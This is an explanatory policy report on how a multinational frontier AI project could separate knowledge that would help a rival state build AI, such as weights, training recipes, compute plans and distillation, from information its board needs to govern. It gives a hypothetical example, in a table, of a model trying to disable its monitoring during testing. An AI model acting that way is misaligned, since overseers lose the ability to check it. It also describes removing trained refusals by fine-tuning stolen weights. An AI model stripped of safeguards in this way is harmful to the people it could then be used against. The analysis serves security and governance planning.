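# Which knowledge in a joint frontier AI project helps a rival build AI, and which is needed only to govern it

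## What is a joint frontier AI project, and why would it divide its knowledge in two?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of these models. In a joint frontier AI project, several states would instead own or govern the programme that builds the model. These are the partner states, and they would make major decisions together through a board.

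The research organisation Forethought makes the case for such a project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people do. Compared with a programme run by the United States alone, a shared one would limit the power of any single country, look more legitimate to everyone else, and perhaps build a lead long enough to allow a pause at a dangerous moment. But it would also be more bureaucratic, and having more participants would make its secrets harder to keep.

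The last of these drawbacks gets much worse when a participant is also a competitor. A partner state needs information to vote. If it also runs its own AI programme, or might one day, it could use some of that information to build its own AI.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and predicts what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, and making a model mostly means finding good values for them.

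Developers start with a compute plan, which sets how many specialised chips they will use, in which data centres and for how many weeks, and how they will divide the computation between experiments, the main run and later refinement. They base the plan on many small trial runs, so that they can find bad design choices before starting a run that occupies a data centre for months. From these trials, staff learn which techniques make a model better or cheaper, and whether a gain on a small model holds on a large one. These lessons are called algorithmic insights, and staff never write down a good part of them.

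Meanwhile, other staff assemble the training data from web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. They throw out duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind to keep, and those choices make up the data mixture.

The next stage is a long training run called pretraining. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The result is a file of weights that gives the model a broad ability to continue text, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

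A freshly pretrained model is awkward to use, so developers post-train it. They give it examples of good answers and then set it thousands of tasks, such as programming problems. A scoring program or a human rater rewards successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The training recipe is the whole procedure up to this point, and consists of the architecture (the layout of the function), the code, the settings, the stages and their order.

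Testers next try to find out what the model can do and what it might do wrong. They prompt it skilfully, give it tools and sometimes train it a little further, because weak testing understates a model's ability. This work is called elicitation, and the scores and write-ups it produces are the evaluation results. Risk staff use these results to write a risk assessment and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When something goes wrong after people start using the model, inside or outside the project, staff write incident reports.

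The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that a world-class AI developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about a third of the European Union's seven-year research fund. This cost is one reason states without a leading AI company find a shared project attractive.

### The main proposals

The most concrete design borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes nine founding members. Five already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15%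 between them. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build the system. If the technology allows, it would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the same six consents. The purpose is to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself.

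Forethought presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, but it wants China to join as an ordinary member and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. Any country with more than 1% of the investment would get a representative on the board of governors, so China would get one if it bought 2%. The draft treaty offers members a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, but it has no clause on information, so it doesn't specify what China's governor could read.

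According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members of the original Intelsat had free access to all inventions, technical data and information, and access to the technology was a main reason the European allies joined. The Soviet Union stayed outside and in 1971 launched a rival satellite network, which remained small. By the 1980s Intelsat also faced competition from friendly states' regional systems, including Europe's EUTELSAT. Forethought does not trace EUTELSAT's satellites to Intelsat's files, so this is weak evidence of leakage, but it does show that members of a joint project may later build competing systems.

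CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other popular model, but proposals based on it are harder to summarise. The American research institute RAND, in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), sorted them into five concepts and found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a "CERN for AI". They also differ on how much partners would see. The International Center for Future Generations wants a European institution with shareholders, and in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* it would make the data sets and research available to participating countries and companies. Public AI (2025) presents an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory run by middle powers on open infrastructure. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) is more restrictive. It takes as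 its precedent the biosafety level 4 laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens, and discusses how to keep research parameters from leaking. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the existing frontier efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent, though security and transparency conflict once a rival is a member.

The European and middle-power versions largely avoid that difficulty by choosing their members. So does the partnership of "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that Washington and Beijing back one laboratory together, which would make the two chief rivals its members.

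The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks a CERN-type project would be very hard to secure. Its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, and he asks how anyone could then prevent the theft of insights, code or models. Fundamental physics does not have this problem. He prefers an "open global investment" model, in which one or more corporations build AGI under a government's rules and investors everywhere may buy shares. Rival governments may buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry far more votes than others, and these might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. A rival's sovereign wealth fund could therefore own a large stake with little voting power.

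An investor might also know little about the company. A stock-market listing requires a company to publish information, and Bostrom gives the risk of revealing strategic information to competitors as one reason several leading AI companies were still private when he wrote. But a company can reduce its disclosure duties by listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, and American defence-industry rules can already restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom accepts that selling shares might not end the competition, since a state such as China might invest heavily and still run its own AGI project for national security reasons.

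No joint frontier project with rival members exists, and no government had announced one by late November 2026. That autumn's diplomacy was about other things. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The same month, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Some sceptics think oversight is a better use of political effort than joint development. In *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, one critic prefers an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The critic would support joint development if a credible package were on offer, but doubts that one is.

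The dialogue between Washington and Beijing comes closest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In the same remarks, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. The United States meanwhile continued to restrict China's access to high-end chips, though it licensed some sales, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So the two rivals were preparing to share knowledge about testing and accidents while one restricted the other's access to the hardware for building AI. A joint project would have to make a similar division between what it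 shares and what it withholds, but within a single organisation.

### Why a rival's seat on the board is a problem

A vote is of little use to someone who does not know what it is about. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is an extreme case. Bostrom writes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and that even they received minimal information. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt's death. These people held high office in the state that owned the project, but they knew too little to govern it.

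Letting every governor read everything also fails, because the rival's governor can take the training recipe home, and the rival's engineers can then skip the experiments that produced it. Partners who foresee this will probably exclude the rival or withhold information from the whole board. Withholding it also keeps partners with no AI programme from learning whether the AI is safe, which is all they wanted to know.

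Forethought's design eases the problem, because members promise not to train models above a set amount of computation (10^27 arithmetic operations, at first) without the project's approval. A partner that keeps this promise has less use for a recipe. If a state left, the project could refuse to unlock the weights for it, and its part of the weights would be useless on its own, but its engineers would still know the techniques they had learned.

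### The uplift test and the decision test

The project therefore has to sort what it knows, item by item, and two questions do most of the sorting.

Under the uplift test, an item is capability-conferring if it lets a rival do significantly more than it could without the item. This comparison matters more than how impressive the item looks. A brilliant technique gives no uplift if the rival's engineers have already read about it in a journal, but a list of failed experiments may save them months. Uplift also depends on the rival, since a state short of chips cannot do much with weights, and on the date, since techniques spread and models age.

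An item passes the decision test, and is therefore governance-relevant, if its contents could change how the board votes on any decision. A clean safety evaluation passes even if it changes nothing, because the board would have voted differently had the result been bad.

This second test only makes sense for a board with real powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one, though for a project that the United States would run alone. The board could approve or block training new models and expanding a system's permissions. Technical staff would report to the project's leadership regularly and whenever a model showed any of a list of specified capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse sets the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for halting work, so that the board learns of problems while it can still choose how to respond.

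An item can pass both tests, one of them, or neither:

| Item | Could it help a rival build or run AI? | Could it change a board decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | Yes: a rival with enough chips could run the model | No: a governor learns nothing from reading trillions of numbers |
| A finding that the model tried to disable its monitoring during a test | No: it contains nothing about how to build a model | Yes: the board might postpone deployment |
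| The compute plan for the next training run | Yes: it shows how a leading project divides its computation between stages | Yes: the board has to approve the run and pay for it |
| A list of the network cables that technicians replaced last month | No | No |

The weights are in the "no" column, even though releasing them is a major decision in Forethought's design, because the governors can make that decision without having the file. They need to know what the model can do and who could misuse it.

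The compute plan is the hard case, and splitting it up is part of the solution. The board can still vote on the money if it sees only the total cost, the number of chips and the finishing date. A rival would learn much less from those figures than from how the compute is divided between stages.

Even a single figure can give away useful information, though. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a report each time effective compute, the computation used multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a certain factor. Suppose the staff report a sixfold rise, and a partner state can tell from the bills it helps to pay that the computation only tripled. The partner can then work out that the project's methods have become twice as efficient, so it knows there are improvements to look for, even though it doesn't know what they are.

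## What would a rival state gain from the model weights?

The weights would give a rival AI capability more directly than anything else a joint project produces, because they are the result of the computing, data and research expertise used in training. A rival that copied them would have the trained model without repeating that work. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights, identified only two other things a thief would need. One is the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights file. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, a text as long as a novel costs about fifty cents. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million.

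The holder can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small set of examples. This could teach it a country's legal system or weapons manuals without the holder having to train a frontier model from scratch.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. To keep a model from helping with dangerous requests, developers train it to refuse them, and they use software to screen requests and staff to close abusive accounts. A stolen copy comes without the software and staff. It still has the trained refusals, but the holder can remove them by training it on examples in which the model complies. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* mentions bioterrorism and mass surveillance among the uses this would allow. The post has no data on how much work it takes, though RAND also thought it quite feasible for a thief to abuse a model without restriction. A board that had approved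 a model because its safeguards held up in testing could not rely on that result for a stolen copy.

### One trillion parameters in numbers

Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, has about a trillion parameters (weights, near enough), according to the model tables of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. If the developer stores each parameter as one byte, the file size is

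10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1 terabyte.

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. A portable hard drive can hold either file, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer the smaller one in a little over two hours.

Running the model is much harder than copying it. The chips have to keep all the weights in their own fast memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of this memory, roughly what recent data-centre chips have, ten chips can hold one copy of the weights. Another six hold the text that the model is working on, so running one copy takes sixteen chips. One copy might handle fifty tasks at once. These are illustrative round numbers, and real ones vary a lot with the model and the software.

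A state with 1,600 such chips could run 100 copies of the model and handle 5,000 tasks at a time. To handle a million at a time, it would need 20,000 copies on 320,000 chips. Copying the file is easy, but a state under American export controls may not be able to buy that many chips.

How much this matters depends on what the rival wants. A military hacking unit or a weapons laboratory with a few hundred scientists could do a great deal with 100 copies, but that would be too few for a government that wants AI workers throughout its economy. A thief would also find it hard to make money from the model. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. China is better placed, but still far behind the United States. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis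 from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

A joint project could weaken this limit if it let members buy frontier chips, as in Forethought's design. A rival member that later obtained the weights would then have the chips as well.

### Stealing the file

RAND concentrated on weights in 2024 partly because it thought defenders had a fair chance of protecting them. Copying out terabytes of data is easier to notice than stealing an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Few people need direct access to the full weights, so developers can build interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French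 company Mistral in 2024.

Two years later, Helen Toner still called stealing a leading model's weights "non-trivial but possible" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She listed three breaches. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Shortly before she testified, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

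None of these thieves took a frontier model's weights. The weights may have been better protected, the thieves may have found something easier to steal, or victims may have missed a theft. A list of known breaches can't show which. But the data stolen in the Mercor breach was about as large as a frontier weights file, so file size alone doesn't prevent theft.

### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

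Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish good open-weight models that anyone can download. The project's weights would therefore help a rival only to the extent that the project's model is better than the best free one.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many test scores. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a gap of three months and 7 points. Both averages may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applies to Epoch's figure, the lag is closer to seven or eight months.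 The paper also warns that the companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would inflate the gap on private tests.

The gap also changes over time. Epoch's estimate of four months uses data up to May 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

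A rival that stole a model its developer already sold to the public would gain a lead of roughly four to eight months over the models it could download for free. The stolen model would work just as well after that, but the lead would be gone unless the rival stole the next model too.

A joint project's weights might keep their value for longer. Epoch compares open models with closed ones that companies have released, but the project might withhold its best model for a year. The lag also stays short only while someone keeps publishing strong open models. Meta championed open models in 2024 but had backed away from them by early 2026, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

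### What the file reveals about how it was made

Banerjee claims that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". That is plausible, because a rival could learn from the file how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect, but not the data mixture, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed, all of which it would want for building the next model.

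The way Chinese companies use their computing budgets gives some indirect support for this. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can study every open-weight model, including those of strong competitors such as DeepSeek. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. Access to other companies' weights has evidently not removed their need to work out for themselves how to build their models.

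The claim is weaker if the developer trained the model on its own research notes, code and internal discussions, as a company might do so that the model can help its engineers. Whoever holds the weights could then ask the model about that material. One reader replied to Banerjee that such material probably isn't in the training data of current models and that prompting might not get it out anyway, but neither of them offers a test.

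A joint project decides what goes into its training data, so it could keep internal documents out and let the model look them up in a separate, guarded store when an engineer asks a question. If it trained on them, it would have to protect the weights as though they contained the training recipe.

A model that can do AI research is a more serious exception. Even if it holds no secrets, a rival could use it to find new methods. Banerjee imagines a company whose unreleased model makes its research five times faster, and a lagging country that steals the model and gets the same speed-up. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated the work itself, with help from its own models, so the figure is hard to compare with others.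 In April, Epoch judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

A shortage of chips would hold the rival back here too. AI developers spend most of their computation on experiments. If a stolen model proposed a thousand good experiments to a state that could run only fifty, most of the proposals would go unused, though the model could still help choose which fifty to run.

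### Using the model without holding it

Partner states will expect to use a model they have paid for, and the project can allow that without handing over the weights. Partners send requests to the project's computers and receive only the answers. The project can screen requests, limit their number and cut a partner off, and a partner can't fine-tune the model unless the project offers that as a service. This access gives a partner some of the benefits of having the weights, on terms the project can change.

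A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The rival picks a skill that its own model (the student) lacks and writes many prompts that call for it. It sends these to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies, if possible with the reasoning that led to them, since the reasoning shows the method as well as the result. It then discards the wrong or useless replies and trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and Just Security describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way.

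DeepSeek demonstrated the effect openly in 2025, with its own R1 as the teacher. The students were four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch's retelling gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
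| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students came close to the teacher. The smallest kept most of the teacher's mathematical ability, as measured by MATH, but little else, judging by its score on GPQA, where guessing alone would score 25% because each question has four options.

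Epoch measures the gain by how much less pretraining computation a model needs to reach a given score. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. This suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test, and Epoch doesn't trust either figure as a general measure. After looking at other cases, it guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computation several-fold but not eliminate it. It also thinks distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and that reaching the frontier in reasoning still takes large-scale training by trial and error.

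The experiment probably overstates what an outsider would get, because DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning, while American companies restrict access to their models' reasoning.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to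 a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this, but gave no direct evidence that it had ordered anything. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

According to SecureWorld, DeepSeek used its campaign to help train its V3 and R1 models, and its sources included Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The original R1 can't have learned from those three models, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and Epoch's tables date them to February, July and August of that year. Later versions could have learned from some of them, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December.

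China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It spent more time defending distillation than denying the specific accusations, so much of the dispute is about whether such distillation is legitimate.

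For a joint project, it matters more how much distillation contributes, and American witnesses disagree about that too. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies use distillation to make near-frontier models without costly innovation. Toner told the Senate the same month that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. She gave at least as much weight to several other factors, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. In her view, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, but not steal a whole model.

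Toner testified before the September advisory came out, but little in it contradicts her. The agencies counted tokens and accounts, which measure how much the companies took but not how much their models improved. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. Epoch's rough estimate also fits Toner's view better than Mahmood's.

A partner state in a joint project could distill the model more easily than these companies, since it would be entitled to an account. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. If 1,000 officials each drew 10,000 tokens a day from the project's model, they would reach that total in 400 days. Most of those tokens would be letters and summaries, which are much less useful for training a student model than worked solutions to hard problems, so a cap on volume would be a poor way to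 distinguish ordinary government use from distillation.

To detect distillation, the project would have to look at what its partners ask, and few governments would let an organisation they share with a rival read their officials' questions. The American agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A private company can do that to a customer, but the project would be deceiving one of its owners, which has a seat on its board.

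## What would a rival gain from training recipes, data mixtures, algorithmic insights and compute plans?

A rival that steals or distills a model can use it straight away, but the model is outdated within months. Know-how takes longer to put to use but usually stays useful for longer, because a rival that learns a better way to train models can apply it to every model it builds afterwards.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which followed its report on weights, argues that stolen weights let a thief use one model, while stolen insights give it the capacity to build frontier AI. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the answers that human raters prefer. A state that stole this technique before publication would not have gained a model, but it could have made every language model it trained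 from then on much more useful.

Only a state that can train models can use a stolen recipe directly. Anyone without chips, data and engineers can do little with it except sell it or pass it to a better-equipped state. The same document can therefore be far more useful to some members of the board than to others.

### How insights leak

The RAND researchers sort insights by the stage at which developers apply them:

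| Kind of insight | Examples | What a rival needs to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, training settings, ways of filtering data | Enough chips for a large training run |
| Post-training | Training on human preferences, cheap ways to fine-tune | A base model, which it can download, and usually far fewer chips |
| Inference (running the finished model) | Compressing the model, serving more users per chip, connecting it to tools | A model and whatever chips it has |

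A state short of chips would probably gain most from post-training and inference insights. It can use post-training methods to improve an open-weight model that someone else pretrained, and an inference method that lets each chip serve twice as many users has the same effect as doubling its serving chips.

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it for their work, where it is (in code, in documents or only in people's heads), and whether outsiders can detect it from the model's behavior. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Outsiders can sometimes learn from a product alone. For example, once OpenAI sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, anyone could see that such models were possible.

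An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability (how well it carries over to other models and hardware) and its shelf life (how long it stays useful). Its shelf life ends when a better technique comes along or somebody else makes the same discovery.

Valuable insights can be easy to steal. The idea behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

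The RAND team asked 20 specialists in AI research and security which attack methods would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. Ten specialists took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The resulting catalogue has 44 methods in nine categories, and the team matched one of five security levels to each class of attacker. The feasibility ratings are expert opinion, and the team did not estimate how much any particular theft would help the thief.

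The specialists worried most about people, because employees reveal information in conversations and conference talks, and former employees take what they know to their next job. The main defence is to divide staff, files and computers into compartments so that nobody has access to everything. At the highest security level, staff work in isolated buildings, may have to live on site, and can't belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

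A joint project would start from a worse position than the companies the RAND team had in mind. One of the 44 methods is to place a candidate in a job at the target organisation, but a partner state may not need to do this secretly, because the treaty might entitle it to send staff.

### How much time better methods would save

Effective compute measures gains from methods and chips on the same scale. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of every run that uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The RAND researchers estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year. Together, these rates would increase effective compute about 15-fold a year (3 × 5).

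Suppose that the project's methods are ten times as efficient as the rival's. The time the rival would otherwise need to make up that factor is

time saved = log(gain) / log(yearly growth).

This gives log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years if only efficiency grows, and log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years (about 10 months) if computation grows too.

The 2.1-year figure applies to a rival that can't get more chips and has to wait for better methods. The 10-month figure applies to a rival whose computing power grows as fast as everyone else's, because more chips would have closed much of the gap anyway. A state under export controls falls somewhere in between. If its computing power only doubled each year, the theft would save it about 15 months.

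At threefold annual growth, the tenfold figure assumes that the project's methods are 2.1 years ahead of the rival's. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay from 2024, estimated that the secrets of American laboratories were worth 10 to 100 times more computing, assuming the laboratories would stay years ahead if they stopped leaks. At the same growth rate, a six-month lead is worth about 1.7 times more computing.

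The threefold rate is disputed. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 models and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same rate from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, also quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

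Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on Epoch's 2024 estimate, guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far.

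Two experimental studies gave lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the gains from known methods and got 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using one public recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and measured 1.57 times a year.

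| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time saved by tenfold better methods, if the rival's computing is fixed | Time saved if its computing grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 5.1 years | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.1 years | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 12 months | 7 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

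The disagreement hardly matters for a rival whose computing keeps pace, because the gain stays between 5 and 13 months. For a rival with a fixed stock of chips, the gain ranges from 7 months to 5 years.

The lowest and highest estimates in the table are probably wrong for a frontier project. Patel and Han worked with tiny models and left out post-training. High estimates can count distilled models as efficient because, as Ho notes, the usual accounting ignores the computation that went into the teacher model. A gain of 3 to 10 times a year seems a reasonable working estimate, though Ho calls the evidence shoddy.

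### Why the real gain is usually smaller

Many ingredients of a frontier training recipe are already public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. A rival that learned a joint project used one of these methods would gain at most a hint that it works at scale. The uplift comes from what the project knows and nobody has published. Barnett's list can't include methods that closed laboratories have kept secret, and the number of these may be growing, since *Situational Awareness* reported in 2024 that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances.

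A rival gains even less from stealing a method it would soon have discovered itself. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less computation. If a rival would have found a method on its own in seven months, stealing it saves seven months at most, however much computation the method saves. The rival also has to train a new model before it benefits, which Epoch assumes takes about three months, and the project moves further ahead in that time.

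Discovering new methods may not take many chips either. Barnett added up the computation that researchers reported using to develop each of the 36 methods. Limiting each method to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states.

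The totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether a method still helps on a large model. Those tests take a lot of compute. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but don't hold up at large scale. A rival with few chips can produce plenty of promising ideas but would struggle to test which ones work at large scale, so the project's record of large-scale tests may be worth more to it than the ideas.

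#### Methods that need many chips to pay off

A shortage of chips also limits what a rival can do with a method it obtains. Suppose the project trains with 10^27 operations and the rival with 10^26, and the project's methods are ten times as efficient. Measured by the rival's methods, the project has 10^28 operations of effective compute, a hundred times as much as the rival. If the rival steals the project's methods, the gap shrinks to tenfold and stays there until the rival gets more chips or better methods than the project's.

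Even this assumes that the methods help a small run as much as a large one, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time, at a range of small sizes up to 29 million parameters. They compared how much computation each design needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at an easy target, and 29 times as much at a harder target, which took more computation. So the better design helped larger runs more.

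Most other improvements didn't behave like this. When the team removed four of the main refinements made to transformers since 2017, the model became somewhat less efficient, by about the same factor at every size. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that depend on scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concluded that the most powerful advances tend to need a lot of computation.

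The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Ho objects that it spans about five orders of magnitude and that efficiency gains might depend on scale differently at the frontier. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out the training of reasoning models. Still, its central comparison rests on direct measurement. Barnett's results don't contradict it, because he counted the resources needed to discover a method, while Gundlach's team measured what a developer gains by using it. A state with few chips may be able to discover a method but gain little from using it.

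If a joint project sold frontier chips to its members, each purchase would therefore raise the value of any recipe the buyer already had.

### Training recipes

A recipe mainly spares a rival from running experiments. DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and the RAND researchers cite analysts who put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The hardware served other purposes too, so the research cost less than the difference between the two figures. But a competitor with the finished recipe in early 2024 could have skipped much of that research and paid little more than the cost of the run.

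A rival can put the computing it saves into a bigger model. For example, a rival might use three-quarters of its computing for experiments and a quarter for the final run. If the recipe and the notes behind it let the rival halve the computing it uses for experiments, the final run can grow from 25% to 62.5% of the total, making it two and a half times as large even without any gain in efficiency.

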